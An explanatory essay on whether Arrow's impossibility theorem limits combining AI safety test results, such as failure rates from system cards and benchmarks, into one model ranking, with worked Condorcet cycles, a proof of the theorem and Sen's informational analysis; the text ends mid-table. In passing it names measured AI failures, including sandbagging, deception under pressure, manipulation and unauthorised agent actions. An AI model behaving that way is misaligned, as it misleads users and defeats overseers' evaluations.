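# Does Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Apply to AI Safety Scores?

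## Safety criteria, failure rates and the wish for one ranking

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem, a result in social choice theory, which studies how a group can combine its members' judgements into one. In outline, the theorem states that no method can combine several rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking and also meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Arrow had voters in mind, but the mathematics does not depend on who or what supplies the rankings. Developers and outside testers now examine AI models for many kinds of failure, and each kind yields its own ranking of the models. If these rankings take the place of voters' rankings, the theorem seems to rule out any sound overall safety ranking. Whether it does depends on what information the tests provide and how much of it the ranking method uses.

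### What a failure rate is

Most of the tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and "agents", which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. A tester picks one kind of failure, such as helping a user write malicious software, and prepares situations in which it could occur. The tester runs the model through them, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides each time whether the failure occurred. A kind of failure on which testers compare models is a criterion. The failure rate is the share of trials in which that failure occurs.

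A failure rate describes a model on a particular set of trials, and a harder set would give the same model a higher rate. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that covers both conversation and robot control, reports that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 67 of 400 trials (17 percent) on ten of its tasks. When the same tasks included a safe way to get the job done, the model acted unsafely in 29 of 400 (7 percent). In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, leading models acted unsafely in 5.4 to 7.4 percent of cases that had a safe route to the goal and in 26.8 to 40.0 percent of cases that had none.

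Developers publish many such rates side by side in a system card, the document that reports the tests on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one underlying model, includes these tests of misuse:

- Harmful requests: single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which the model should decline or redirect. The grading is strict. Graders flagged many responses that discouraged drug use but still included procedural detail.
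- Malicious coding: 61 prompts that ask a coding agent for things like malware, each run ten times.
- Malicious computer use: 112 tasks, some of which involve surveillance or the spread of harmful content, for an agent that operates a computer.

Anthropic reports how often the models behaved well, so the failure rates here are 100 minus those figures. These rates apply to the models without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

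| Failure rate in percent | Fable/Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 5.33 | 3.66 | 3.33 |
| Malicious coding | 9.7 | 16.4 | 9.3 |
| Malicious computer use | 14.29 | 6.25 | 15.32 |

Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate on the first two criteria and the highest on the third. Opus 5 does best on computer use and clearly worst on coding. No model is safest on every row, so the table alone does not show which model is safest overall.

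Larger comparisons run into the same difficulty. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, reports the results of 14 models on nine tests of serious risks. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best average, but it behaved safely only 1.11 percent of the time on the manipulation test, tying for last place. Some of this disagreement between tests may be hard to remove through better engineering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that improving one area of responsible AI can worsen another, for example when better privacy reduces fairness, and that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs.

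### The demand for a single order

People who use test results usually have one decision to make. A firm that wants a model for customer service has to choose one, and a table in which every model scores best on at least one test does not settle the choice. A regulator with a small staff has to decide which models to inspect first. Members of the public have little time to study nine separate tests, so it is natural for them to ask which model is safest.

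Several organisations publish a single overall safety rating for each model. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover, among other things, resistance to attempts to break a model's safeguards, deliberate false answers under pressure, and harmful actions in text-based games. Claude Opus 4.5, then newly released, ranked as the safest frontier model with a score of 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index that gives each model one letter grade, based on four equally weighted dimensions derived partly from the requirements of the European Union's AI Act.

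The best-known exercise of this type, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies instead of models. Experts assess the safety practices of nine AI companies in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The letter grades correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. News coverage treated the results as a ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, gave the leading scores to two decimal places (2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI, 2.01 for Google DeepMind) and linked them to questions about how well vendors govern themselves.

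All of these indices take an average at some step. A more cautious scorer might consider deception and malicious coding too different to add up, and instead compare only which model does better on each criterion, but that method has its own problem.

### Three models and a circle

Suppose a tester compares three models, A, B and C, on three criteria: harmful compliance (carrying out a harmful request), deception (misleading the user) and unauthorised action (acting as an agent in ways the user has not permitted). The figures below are invented, and each assumes 1,000 trials, so A's 1 percent rate of harmful compliance means 10 failures.

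| Failure rate in percent (lower is better) | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1 | 4 | 10 | A, B, C |
| Deception | 30 | 10 | 20 | B, C, A |
| Unauthorised action | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | C, A, B |

The scorer now takes the models two at a time and lets each criterion cast one vote:

- A against B: A does better on harmful compliance and on unauthorised action, so A wins by two to one.
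- B against C: B does better on harmful compliance and on deception, so B wins by two to one.
- C against A: C does better on deception and on unauthorised action, so C wins by two to one.

A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A, so the result has no safest model. Whichever model a buyer picks, another ranks higher on two of the three criteria.

This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in 1785. In his version, three voters rank three options and decide each pair by majority. Every voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are not transitive. Transitivity means that if X is ahead of Y and Y is ahead of Z, then X is also ahead of Z. Arrow's theorem extends the problem from majority voting to a very wide class of methods.

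The paradox also occurs in real test data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark's metrics as voters and its models as candidates. It uses results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, taken from HELM, an evaluation framework that records speed and length of output as well as accuracy. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter output, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter output. Each model therefore beat the next on two of the three metrics, forming a circle. A search over sets of three metrics found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Circles are thus easy to find by searching, but 23 models make 1,771 possible trios in each subject, so this figure does not measure how likely any particular trio is to form one.

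Those metrics measure accuracy and efficiency, but safety tests can produce the same pattern. Three of the nine tests in *DeepSight* cover sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do), manipulation, and false statements under pressure (the MASK test). The percentages below are rates of safe behaviour, so higher is better.

| Safe behaviour in percent | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | GPT-4o |
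|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 83.67 | 80.92 | 79.58 |
| Manipulation | 27.78 | 4.44 | 33.33 |
| MASK | 35.65 | 75.16 | 42.68 |

Gemini-3-Flash beats Claude-Sonnet-4.5 on two of three tests, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 beats GPT-4o on two of the same three, and GPT-4o beats Gemini-3-Flash on two of them. This cycle depends on which tests are chosen. GPT-4o beats each of the other two models by five tests to four when all nine tests are counted, so the cycle disappears.

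A scorer can still produce a ranking when majorities form a circle, but the order then depends heavily on the method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three established voting methods each put a different option first, using the same ballots. The invented safety figures are even harder to rank. Each model comes first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third, so a method that awards points for each place gives all three the same total. As long as the criteria count equally, the rank orders give no basis for placing one model above another.

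### What happens when the scorer adds the rates

The table of invented figures, however, gives failure rates as well as rank orders. Adding each model's three rates gives 32 for A, 16 for B and 30.5 for C, so the order from safest to least safe is B, C, A, with no circle. This method cannot produce a circle from any set of figures, because it gives each model a single number, and numbers can always be ordered from smallest to largest (ties aside).

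Adding the scores puts B ahead of C and C ahead of A, as the majority of criteria do, but it reverses the majority's ranking of A over B. A beat B by two votes to one, but it won by only 3 percentage points on harmful compliance and 1 point on unauthorised action, and lost by 20 points on deception. The vote count gives all three differences equal weight.

The same reversal occurs in Anthropic's figures for the Claude models, which contain no circle. Sonnet 5 beats each rival on two of the three criteria, so a majority count ranks it safest. Adding up each model's three figures puts Opus 5 first with 26.31, followed by Sonnet 5 with 27.95 and the 5.1 model with 29.32. One of Sonnet 5's wins over the 5.1 model is by 9.3 to 9.7 percent on malicious coding, a difference of two or three runs out of 610. A majority count gives that win the same weight as Opus 5's lead of about nine points on computer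 use.

The two methods use different kinds of information. Ordinal information gives only the order of the models, from best to worst. Cardinal information also includes how large the differences between them are. In a race, the finishing places are ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal. Anyone who has the times can work out the places, but not the other way round. Similarly, A would rank last on deception whether it deceived users in 21 percent of trials or in 99 percent, and a scorer who sees only the ranks cannot tell which.

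Some safety criteria provide only a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues mention interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. They point out that averaging requires meaningful differences between scores, which such a criterion does not provide. Failure rates are numerical, but adding them also assumes that one percentage point of deception matters as much as one point of unauthorised action, which needs separate justification.

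The circle among A, B and C has two possible explanations. The models may fail in such different ways that no overall order of safety exists, in which case the sum of 16 for B is falsely precise and a better formula will not identify the safest model. Or the circle may come from the method, because the scorer had the failure rates but kept only the ranks, losing the information that would have settled the order. In that case, a theorem about combining rankings may have little bearing on a scorer who uses the rates themselves.

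## Arrow's theorem restated for criteria instead of voters

Arrow's theorem concerns ranking rules, which are procedures that use only each criterion's ranking of the models to produce one overall ranking. Placing one model above another if it does better on most criteria is a ranking rule, and so is awarding points for each place in a criterion's ranking. Adding up failure rates is not, because the sum requires the rates themselves.

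### The five conditions

The five conditions below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), with criteria in place of voters and models in place of candidates.

- Unrestricted domain: The rule must return an order for every logically possible pattern of results. One criterion can order three models in 13 ways, counting ties, so three criteria allow 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 patterns.
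- Complete ordering: The overall result must compare every pair of models and be transitive. Two models may tie, but a circle like the one among A, B and C breaks the condition.
- Weak Pareto: If every criterion puts X strictly ahead of Y, the overall order must do so too. B beats C on harmful compliance and deception. If B also beat C on unauthorised action, the rule would have to rank B above C.
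- Non-dictatorship: No single criterion may settle every pair on which it has a strict view. A rule that ranks models by deception alone breaks this condition. So does a rule that ranks by deception and uses the other criteria only to break ties.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: The overall order of two models may depend only on how each criterion orders those two. Suppose a retest moves C up or down on some criterion, while A and B keep their order on every criterion. The overall order of A and B must then stay the same.

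By Arrow's theorem, no ranking rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three models and a finite number of criteria (at least two).

A rule can meet any four of the conditions at once. Each of the simple rules in the table breaks one condition and meets the other four when there are three models and three criteria.

| Ranking rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority of criteria, pair by pair | Complete ordering |
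| Points for each place, added up | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Deception alone | Non-dictatorship |
| Alphabetical order, whatever the results | Weak Pareto |

A scorer could also give up the unrestricted domain. If two of the three criteria always gave the same strict order, though not always the same two, a majority count would return that shared order and no circle could arise. With only two models there is no conflict, since a circle needs three.

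### The proof

Others have found many proofs of the theorem since Arrow's original. Cato notes that most of them use groups of criteria (or voters) that can force a result. The version here follows the lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011), which adapt a proof by Amartya Sen. The notes leave out ties for simplicity, but a definition from Sen's earlier version (1970), reproduced in Goldman's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (1998), makes ties easy to include.

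The proof starts with any ranking rule that meets four of the conditions (unrestricted domain, complete ordering, weak Pareto and independence) and shows that one criterion must then be a dictator. It needs two definitions:

- A group of criteria is decisive for X over Y if X comes out strictly ahead overall whenever every criterion in the group puts X strictly ahead of Y, however the other criteria order the two.
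- A group is almost decisive for X over Y if X comes out strictly ahead overall whenever every criterion in the group puts X strictly ahead of Y and every other criterion puts Y strictly ahead of X.

An almost decisive group of criteria is guaranteed to determine the ranking of a pair only when all the other criteria disagree with it. Under majority rule with three criteria, any two of them are decisive for every pair.

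#### A group that settles one pair settles every pair

Suppose a group of criteria, G, is almost decisive for A over B. Because the domain is unrestricted, we can pick any pattern of results we like. Let every criterion in G give the order A, B, C. Let every criterion outside G put B ahead of both A and C, and let it order A and C in any way at all. Then:

1. A is ahead of B overall, because G is almost decisive for A over B and all the other criteria disagree.
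2. B is ahead of C overall, by weak Pareto, because every criterion puts B ahead of C.
3. A is therefore ahead of C overall, by transitivity.

The criteria outside G could order A and C either way, and A still ranked above C overall. By independence, the overall order of A and C depends only on how each criterion orders those two, so the position of B makes no difference. Therefore, whenever every criterion in G ranks A above C, the overall order does too, which means that G is decisive for A over C.

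This argument replaced B, the lower model of the pair, with C. A similar argument replaces A, the upper model. Let every criterion in G rank the models C, A, B, and let every other criterion rank both C and B ahead of A, in either order. C is ahead of A by weak Pareto, and A is ahead of B because G is almost decisive for that pair. So C is ahead of B, and G is decisive for C over B.

Repeating the two replacements extends G's decisiveness to every pair. A over C leads to both B over C and A over B, and G is now fully decisive for A over B. C over B leads to C over A, and B over C leads to B over A. If there are more than three models, the same replacements add the others one at a time. This result is called the field expansion lemma.

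#### A decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one

The circle among A, B and C now becomes useful. Suppose that harmful compliance and deception together form a decisive group, and consider the rank orders from the invented results:

- Harmful compliance: A, B, C
- Deception: B, C, A
- Unauthorised action: C, A, B

B ranks above C on both criteria in the group, so B ranks above C overall. The rule must also rank A against C, and there are two possibilities.

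If A is ahead of C overall, the overall ranking agrees with harmful compliance alone, since the other two criteria put C ahead of A. By independence, A must then be ahead of C overall whenever harmful compliance puts A ahead of C and the other two criteria put C ahead of A. Harmful compliance is therefore almost decisive for A over C, and by field expansion it is decisive for every pair.

If A is not ahead of C, then C is at least level with A. B is ahead of C, so by transitivity B is ahead of A. Only deception puts B ahead of A, so by the same reasoning it is almost decisive for B over A, and therefore decisive for every pair.

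In both cases, one of the two criteria is decisive on its own. The same argument works for any decisive group of more than one criterion. The group is divided into two parts, the first with the order A, B, C and the second with the order B, C, A. Any criteria outside the group have the order C, A, B. One of the two parts must then be decisive, a result called the group contraction lemma.

#### One criterion decides alone

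Weak Pareto makes the group of all criteria decisive. Applying group contraction repeatedly gives smaller and smaller decisive groups until only one criterion is left, since the number of criteria is finite. The overall ranking must follow that criterion whenever it ranks one option strictly above another, which violates non-dictatorship. So no ranking rule can meet all five conditions.

Group contraction assumes that the rule returns a transitive order. A majority count of three criteria is therefore not a counterexample, even though any two criteria are decisive under it and no single one is, because it returns a cycle on these results.

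### The step that uses only rank order

Weak Pareto and transitivity would work equally well in a proof about numerical scores. Only the use of independence depends on rank order, because it extends a result from one pattern to every other pattern in which the criteria order the two models the same way. In the second case above, the rule put B ahead of A although B ranked higher only on deception. By independence, B must then come out ahead whenever the criteria divide that way, whether its advantage on deception is large or tiny.

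The inference fails for a scorer who adds failure rates. B ranks as safer, with a total of 16 against A's 32, only because its deception rate is 10 percent and A's is 30. Suppose A's deception rate were 11 percent and the other rates stayed the same. B would still do better on deception and worse on the other two criteria, so every criterion would order A and B as before. But A would now rank as safer, with a total of 13 against B's 16. Deception outweighs the other criteria only when the gap in deception rates is large enough, so it is not almost decisive, and the proof cannot continue.

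So adding failure rates breaks Arrow's independence condition, even though C plays no part in the comparison of A and B. The condition excludes information about both other models and the size of the gaps. Sen later separated these two restrictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow left out the size of the gaps because he thought that one person's strength of preference could not be meaningfully compared with another's.

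### The dispute in engineering design

Researchers have applied the theorem to criteria for decades. Arrow and Hervé Raynaud wrote a book in 1986 on industrial decisions that involve several criteria. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) applied the theorem to the choice between scientific theories, with criteria such as simplicity, scope and fit to data in place of voters.

Researchers in engineering design have disputed whether this is legitimate. An engineer who compares several designs on cost, weight and strength has much the same problem as a tester who compares several models on three kinds of failure. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) describes the main exchange. In 1996 Hazelrigg argued that Arrow's theorem undermines popular design methods such as quality function deployment, which translates customers' wishes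 into technical targets. These methods assume that customers as a group have a level of satisfaction to maximise, but Hazelrigg held that satisfaction "taken in the aggregate for the group of customers, does not exist". His argument is close to Arrow's original setting, since customers are people with preferences.

Scott and Antonsson (1999) replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem bears only indirectly on design. In their view, a design decision depends on combining engineering criteria, even though many people may take part in it. Unlike Arrow's voters, engineers also compare degrees of preference explicitly, for example when they judge how much extra cost a gain in strength is worth.

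Scott and Antonsson also argued that preferences over designs are usually single-peaked, because engineering requirements nearly always take one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Gaertner (2018) quotes and rejects this argument in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*. Rankings are single-peaked if all the options can be placed along one line so that each ranking has a best point and falls away on both sides of it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of such rankings never produces a majority cycle.

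Gaertner's counterexample has four options, a to d, in order of increasing power:

| Criterion | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Weight | a, b, c, d |
| Power-to-weight ratio | c, b, d, a |
| Cost | d, a, b, c |

Each criterion is simple by itself, since low weight, a high power-to-weight ratio and low cost are all good. But without option c, the three rankings are a, b, d; b, d, a; and d, a, b, which form the same circle as models A, B and C. Black's result requires a single line that suits all the criteria, and here each criterion has its own line. The failure rates are an even clearer example, because less is better on all three invented criteria and the majority count still goes in a circle.

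This defeats the argument from single-peaked preferences, but not the point about comparing degrees. If engineers can say how much of one quality makes up for a given loss in another, they have information that a ranking rule doesn't use. The theorem would still hold for ranking rules, but engineers wouldn't have to use them.

The philosopher Maarten Franssen took the opposite view in 2005. According to Jacobs and colleagues, he held that combining criteria is structurally the same problem as combining people's preferences, and that Arrow's conditions are reasonable for engineering if interpreted correctly. *Design research programs* likewise calls the two problems "isomorphic", meaning they have the same form.

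Franssen did see one difference between voters and criteria. Elections normally treat all voters equally, whereas criteria are seldom equally important. Gaertner answers that a scorer can count an important criterion more than once, or add another closely related criterion. In any case, the theorem still applies when weights are unequal, because none of Arrow's five conditions requires equal weights.

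The three models show why. Suppose a scorer decides each pair by a weighted majority, in which deception and unauthorised action count once each and harmful compliance counts for more:

- If harmful compliance counts for less than two, C still beats A and the circle remains.
- If it counts for exactly two, A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie, so the result is not transitive.
- If it counts for more than two, it outweighs the other criteria combined and becomes a dictator.

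### Preferences and performances

Jacobs and colleagues think part of the dispute comes from confusing preferences with performances. A preference is a person's ranking of the options, while a performance is how well an option does on a criterion. Hazelrigg wrote about combining customers' preferences, and Scott and Antonsson about combining performances, so each side could be right about its own problem. The same confusion affected a later argument over the Pugh method, in which a design team compares each proposal with a reference design. The two sides disagreed about whether the team votes. Voting matters if the theorem is about the team members' preferences, but combining performances raises Arrow's problem even if nobody votes.

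AI safety involves both measured performance, such as failure rates, and expert judgement. When experts disagree about which model is safest, a group ranking has to combine their judgements, which is closer to Arrow's original problem. The Future of Life Institute's index has to combine its experts' views as well as the results for its six domains.

Jacobs and colleagues knew of nobody who had explicitly rewritten Arrow's conditions for performances, so they did it themselves. Non-dictatorship becomes "non-dominance", which means that no single criterion may determine the overall result. Independence now requires that the overall comparison of two designs depend only on the performances of those two. They conclude that no general method meets all the rewritten conditions when there are at least three designs and a finite number of criteria.

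To illustrate the problem, the paper scores three designs, here called P, Q and R, in two ways. One uses a five-point scale. The other gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

| Criterion | Five-point scale (P, Q, R) | Points for places (P, Q, R) |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Safety | 5, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Controllability | 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Revenues | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
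| Total | 14, 13, 11 | 8, 9, 7 |

P wins on the five-point scale and Q wins when the designs are scored by place, although every criterion orders the designs the same way in both columns. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this difference to a violation of independence. They read the five-point numbers as ranks among five designs, which would mean that the two designs left out of the table influence the result.

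However, their key to the scale runs from "inadequate" to "excellent", which suggests that the numbers are grades. If so, the reversal has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve missing designs. P leads Q by four points on safety and trails by one point on each of the other three criteria, so it wins by one. Converting grades to places shrinks the safety lead to two points and leaves the other gaps unchanged, so P loses by one. The result changes because the conversion discards information about the size of the gaps. The total on the five-point scale may still be wrong because, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, such points may show only an order, in which case adding them is meaningless.

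Some engineers accept the theorem but doubt that it matters much in practice. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) defend a method of pairwise comparison that gives the same results as awarding points by rank. They concede that the method violates independence and that the theoretical consequences are "devastating", but they are not convinced that the practical consequences are.

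McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017) argue in *Impossible by design?* that whether Arrow's theorem applies depends on the stage of a project. Early on, team members disagree about which criteria matter and how to measure them, so the team faces a problem of social choice and the theorem applies. In their view, it no longer applies once the team has agreed on the criteria.

This goes too far, because the criteria still conflict after people agree on them. A single tester who is certain that harmful compliance, deception and unauthorised action are the right criteria still gets a circular ranking from a majority count. However, McComb and colleagues also assume that the team has an agreed reference point and scale for measuring quality. If that scale lets the team weigh a loss on one criterion against a gain on another, it adds information that ranking rules lack and that an agreed list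 of criteria does not provide.

### Why the conditions need a new defence

Franssen is right about the mathematics, because the proof works for any set of rank orders, whether they come from voters, customers or safety tests. But the theorem matters only to someone who has reason to accept all five of its conditions, and Arrow's reasons for accepting them were about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he called the conditions "value judgments" that express the sovereignty and rationality of citizens.

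Voters have a claim to fair treatment, but criteria do not. If an election ignores one voter's ballot, that voter has a complaint, even if the outcome is good for everyone else. If a scorer ignores the deception test, this may harm the people who use the model. How serious the harm is depends on how often the model deceives them and what happens as a result, and a rank order doesn't include that information.

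The reasons for each condition change when criteria replace voters. Arrow thought that nobody could oppose weak Pareto except on a philosophy of systematically denying people what they want. Criteria do not want anything, so the defence has to be that a model which fails less often in every way is safer. For voters, non-dictatorship prevents one citizen from ruling the rest. Scott and Antonsson reject dictatorship by a single criterion because they consider it irrational to decide a design on one criterion.

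Arrow required an unrestricted domain because the designer of a voting system does not know in advance what people will prefer. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that this does not carry over to moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a person, always ranks the same options the same way. A tester could reply that the test results are still unknown when the scorer chooses the rule.

Arrow defended independence by arguing that nobody can observe people's preferences among options that are not available. Later writers added that the condition protects against voters who misstate their preferences to get a better outcome. Neither reason applies well to failure rates, because a tester can measure the failure rate of a model that is no longer on sale, and a criterion has no preferred outcome.

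Complete ordering is the easiest condition to transfer, because Arrow's later defence of it concerns the final choice rather than the voters. He wanted the choice not to depend on the path taken to it, and such dependence is as awkward for a buyer of AI models as for an electorate. A buyer who compares A with B and then the winner with C, by majority each time, ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B.

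Jacobs and colleagues observe that if preferences can be compared between people, the comparison can refer to one value, such as human welfare. Design criteria may relate to different values, so a method for comparing people's preferences would not automatically work for criteria.

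## Sen's diagnosis: what the theorem assumes about information

Ranking rules ignore the size of a lead because they take only rank orders as input. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, the economist Amartya Sen instead used rules that take a number from each person for each option. He could then set, as a separate condition, how much of the information in those numbers a rule may use.

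Sen used the numbers to measure people's welfare, but they can measure other things. As d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, the same framework suits any decision with several objectives. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies it to choosing between scientific theories. The framework also fits safety criteria, with a model's failure rates as its scores.

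### Scores and the information in them

A scoring rule, which Sen calls a "social welfare functional", takes a table of scores and returns one overall order of the models. Ranking models by the sum of their failure rates is a scoring rule. Awarding points for places also counts, because the scores determine the places, even though the rule ignores everything else about the scores.

Two tables of numbers can look different and still carry the same information, as when one lists temperatures in Celsius and the other lists the same temperatures in Fahrenheit. A method that ranks cities by climate should give the same order for both. An invariance condition requires the overall order to stay the same when the scores are re-expressed in any way that is said to preserve their information. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes this as sorting all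 possible tables into groups, where tables in the same group count as the same information. The rule must return the same order for every table in a group, so fewer rules meet the condition when the groups are larger.

One invariance condition reproduces Arrow's setting. It treats scores as ordinal and as not comparable across criteria, so a scorer may re-express each criterion separately in any way that keeps its order. The deception rates of the three models could change like this:

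| Deception score (lower is better) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Re-expressed | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |

Both rows put B first, C second and A third, so under the condition they carry the same information. Adding the rates violates the condition, because the new row changes the totals to 13 for A, 16 for B and 21 for C, which changes the order from B, C, A to A, B, C.

Arrow's choice to work with so little information reflected the economics of his time. Roberts traces the doubts about comparing people's welfare to Lionel Robbins, who declared such comparisons meaningless in 1935. *Individual and Social Welfare A Bayesian Perspective* (2022), a lecture to economists, blames the profession for applying 1920s philosophy of science to welfare without enough thought. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, argued more generally that conditions on a rule often work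 by making some type of information "inadmissible". Anyone who accepts such a condition should therefore be able to explain why that information should not count.

### The two parts of Arrow's independence condition

Sen replaced Arrow's independence condition with a weaker one, independence of irrelevant scores. The overall order of A and B may now depend on their scores, not only on how each criterion orders them. Adding failure rates satisfies this condition because C's rates don't affect the totals of A and B.

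Baccelli (2022) shows in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that if the rule must handle every possible table, Arrow's condition is equivalent to independence of irrelevant scores combined with the ordinal invariance condition above.

Arrow's condition implies both parts. If A and B have the same scores in two tables, every criterion orders them the same way in both, so Arrow's condition requires the same overall order of A and B. If a re-expression keeps the order within each criterion, Arrow's condition requires the overall order of every pair to stay the same, so the whole overall order is unchanged.

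For the converse, suppose a rule meets both parts, and take two tables in which every criterion orders A and B the same way but the scores differ.

1. Re-express each criterion in the first table so that A and B receive the scores they have in the second. Some order-preserving change will always do this, because the criterion orders A and B the same way in both tables.
2. By ordinal invariance, the overall order stays the same.
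3. The re-expressed table now agrees with the second table on the scores of A and B. By independence of irrelevant scores, the two tables give the same overall order of A and B.
4. The original first table and the second table therefore agree about A and B, which is what Arrow's condition requires.

C's scores may still differ between the re-expressed table and the second one, but independence of irrelevant scores means that difference doesn't matter. The argument also relies on the unrestricted domain, because the rule has to return an order for the re-expressed table even if no tester has ever seen such results.

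A rule can obey one part and break the other. Adding rates obeys independence of irrelevant scores but breaks ordinal invariance. Awarding points for places does the opposite. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, each model gets 3 points on the invented results. If C's rate of unauthorised action rose from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, C would fall between A and B on that criterion, and A would lead B by 4 points to 3 even though neither model's own scores had changed.

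So a scorer who accepts Arrow's independence condition accepts two restrictions, and each needs its own justification. Keeping C out of a comparison between A and B may well be sensible, but that doesn't justify ignoring whether B leads A on deception by 20 points or by one.

### Why numbers alone do not help

It is tempting to conclude that any numerical scale defeats the theorem. Sen proved that this is wrong. Suppose the scores are cardinal, so that the relative size of gaps within a criterion has meaning, but each criterion has its own unit and its own zero. A scorer may then replace every score on a criterion by

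new score = k × old score + s,

where k is any positive number and s is any number. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit has this form, with k = 1.8 and s = 32. Because the criteria are not comparable, the scorer may choose a different k and s for each.

This is a much narrower set of changes than the ordinal condition allows, but for two models it makes no difference. Let A and B have scores x and y on some criterion, and pick any other two scores, x′ and y′, that stand in the same order. Now set

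k = (x′ − y′) / (x − y) and s = y′ − k × y.

The two gaps have the same sign, so k is positive. Putting x and y into the formula gives x′ and y′. (If A and B tie, the new scores must tie too, and the scorer sets k = 1 and s = y′ − y.) The formula can therefore turn any pair of scores into any other pair in the same order.

A and B have deception rates of 30 and 10. Multiplying both by k = 0.05 and adding s = 9.5 gives 11 and 10, while using k = 4.9 and s = −48 gives 99 and 1. A rule that respects this invariance and uses only the scores of A and B must therefore treat a 1-point gap and a 98-point gap alike.

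The proof that Arrow's condition splits into two parts now works again with one change. Its first step needs a re-expression that gives A and B their scores in the second table, and the formula provides one. The other steps are unchanged, so the rule satisfies Arrow's full independence condition. If the rule also satisfies unrestricted domain, complete ordering and weak Pareto, Arrow's theorem applies and one criterion is a dictator.

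Sen concluded that cardinal scores alone do not seem to avoid the impossibility (Baccelli quotes him as saying that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons"). Roberts explains that cardinal scores do contain more information than a rank order, but the extra information always concerns at least three models. For example, C lies exactly halfway between B and A in both the original deception rates (10, 20, 30) and the re-expressed rates (10, 10.5, 11). Every permitted change preserves that fact, so it is real information. But a scorer who compares A with B cannot use it without looking at C, which independence of irrelevant scores forbids.

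The result matters for anyone who wants to settle a safety ranking by collecting numbers. Suppose a scorer adds the three rates with equal weights but also holds that each criterion has its own arbitrary scale. Multiplying the deception scores by 0.05 would then lose no information, but it would change the winner. The scorer can keep the sum only by claiming that the three scales are linked.

Economists have found similar results for rules that produce numbers for society as well as an order. These studies use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which measure strength of preference through choices between gambles and have an arbitrary zero and unit. Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's theorem would still hold if individuals and society both expressed their preferences in this way. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for continuous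 rules, in which small changes in the inputs can't cause jumps in the result, and showed that the conjecture fails without continuity. Hylland (1980) is a short comment of the same name on their paper.

Chichilnisky proves another impossibility result in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*. When the number of choices is finite, no rule for combining cardinal preferences can be continuous, treat everyone alike and respect unanimity at the same time. The equal-treatment requirement suits people better than it suits safety criteria.

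### What each kind of comparability permits

Sen's proof relies on being free to choose two numbers, a multiplier k and a shift s, for each criterion. If the zero point is fixed, the scorer can't use s, and the proof fails. A scorer who wants to turn A's deception score of 30 into 11 must then multiply by 11/30, which turns B's 10 into about 3.7 and keeps A's score at three times B's. The proof also fails if the scales of different criteria are linked, because the scorer can no longer choose k and s separately for each criterion.

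The table lists the main cases. Its last column assumes the rule meets the other requirements: unrestricted domain (for the scores in question), complete ordering, weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant scores. "Own" means each criterion may have a different value, and "shared" means all criteria have the same one.

| Information in the scores | Changes that preserve it | A statement that keeps its meaning | Rules that remain |
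|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | Any order-preserving change, own for each criterion | A does worse than B on deception | Dictatorship |
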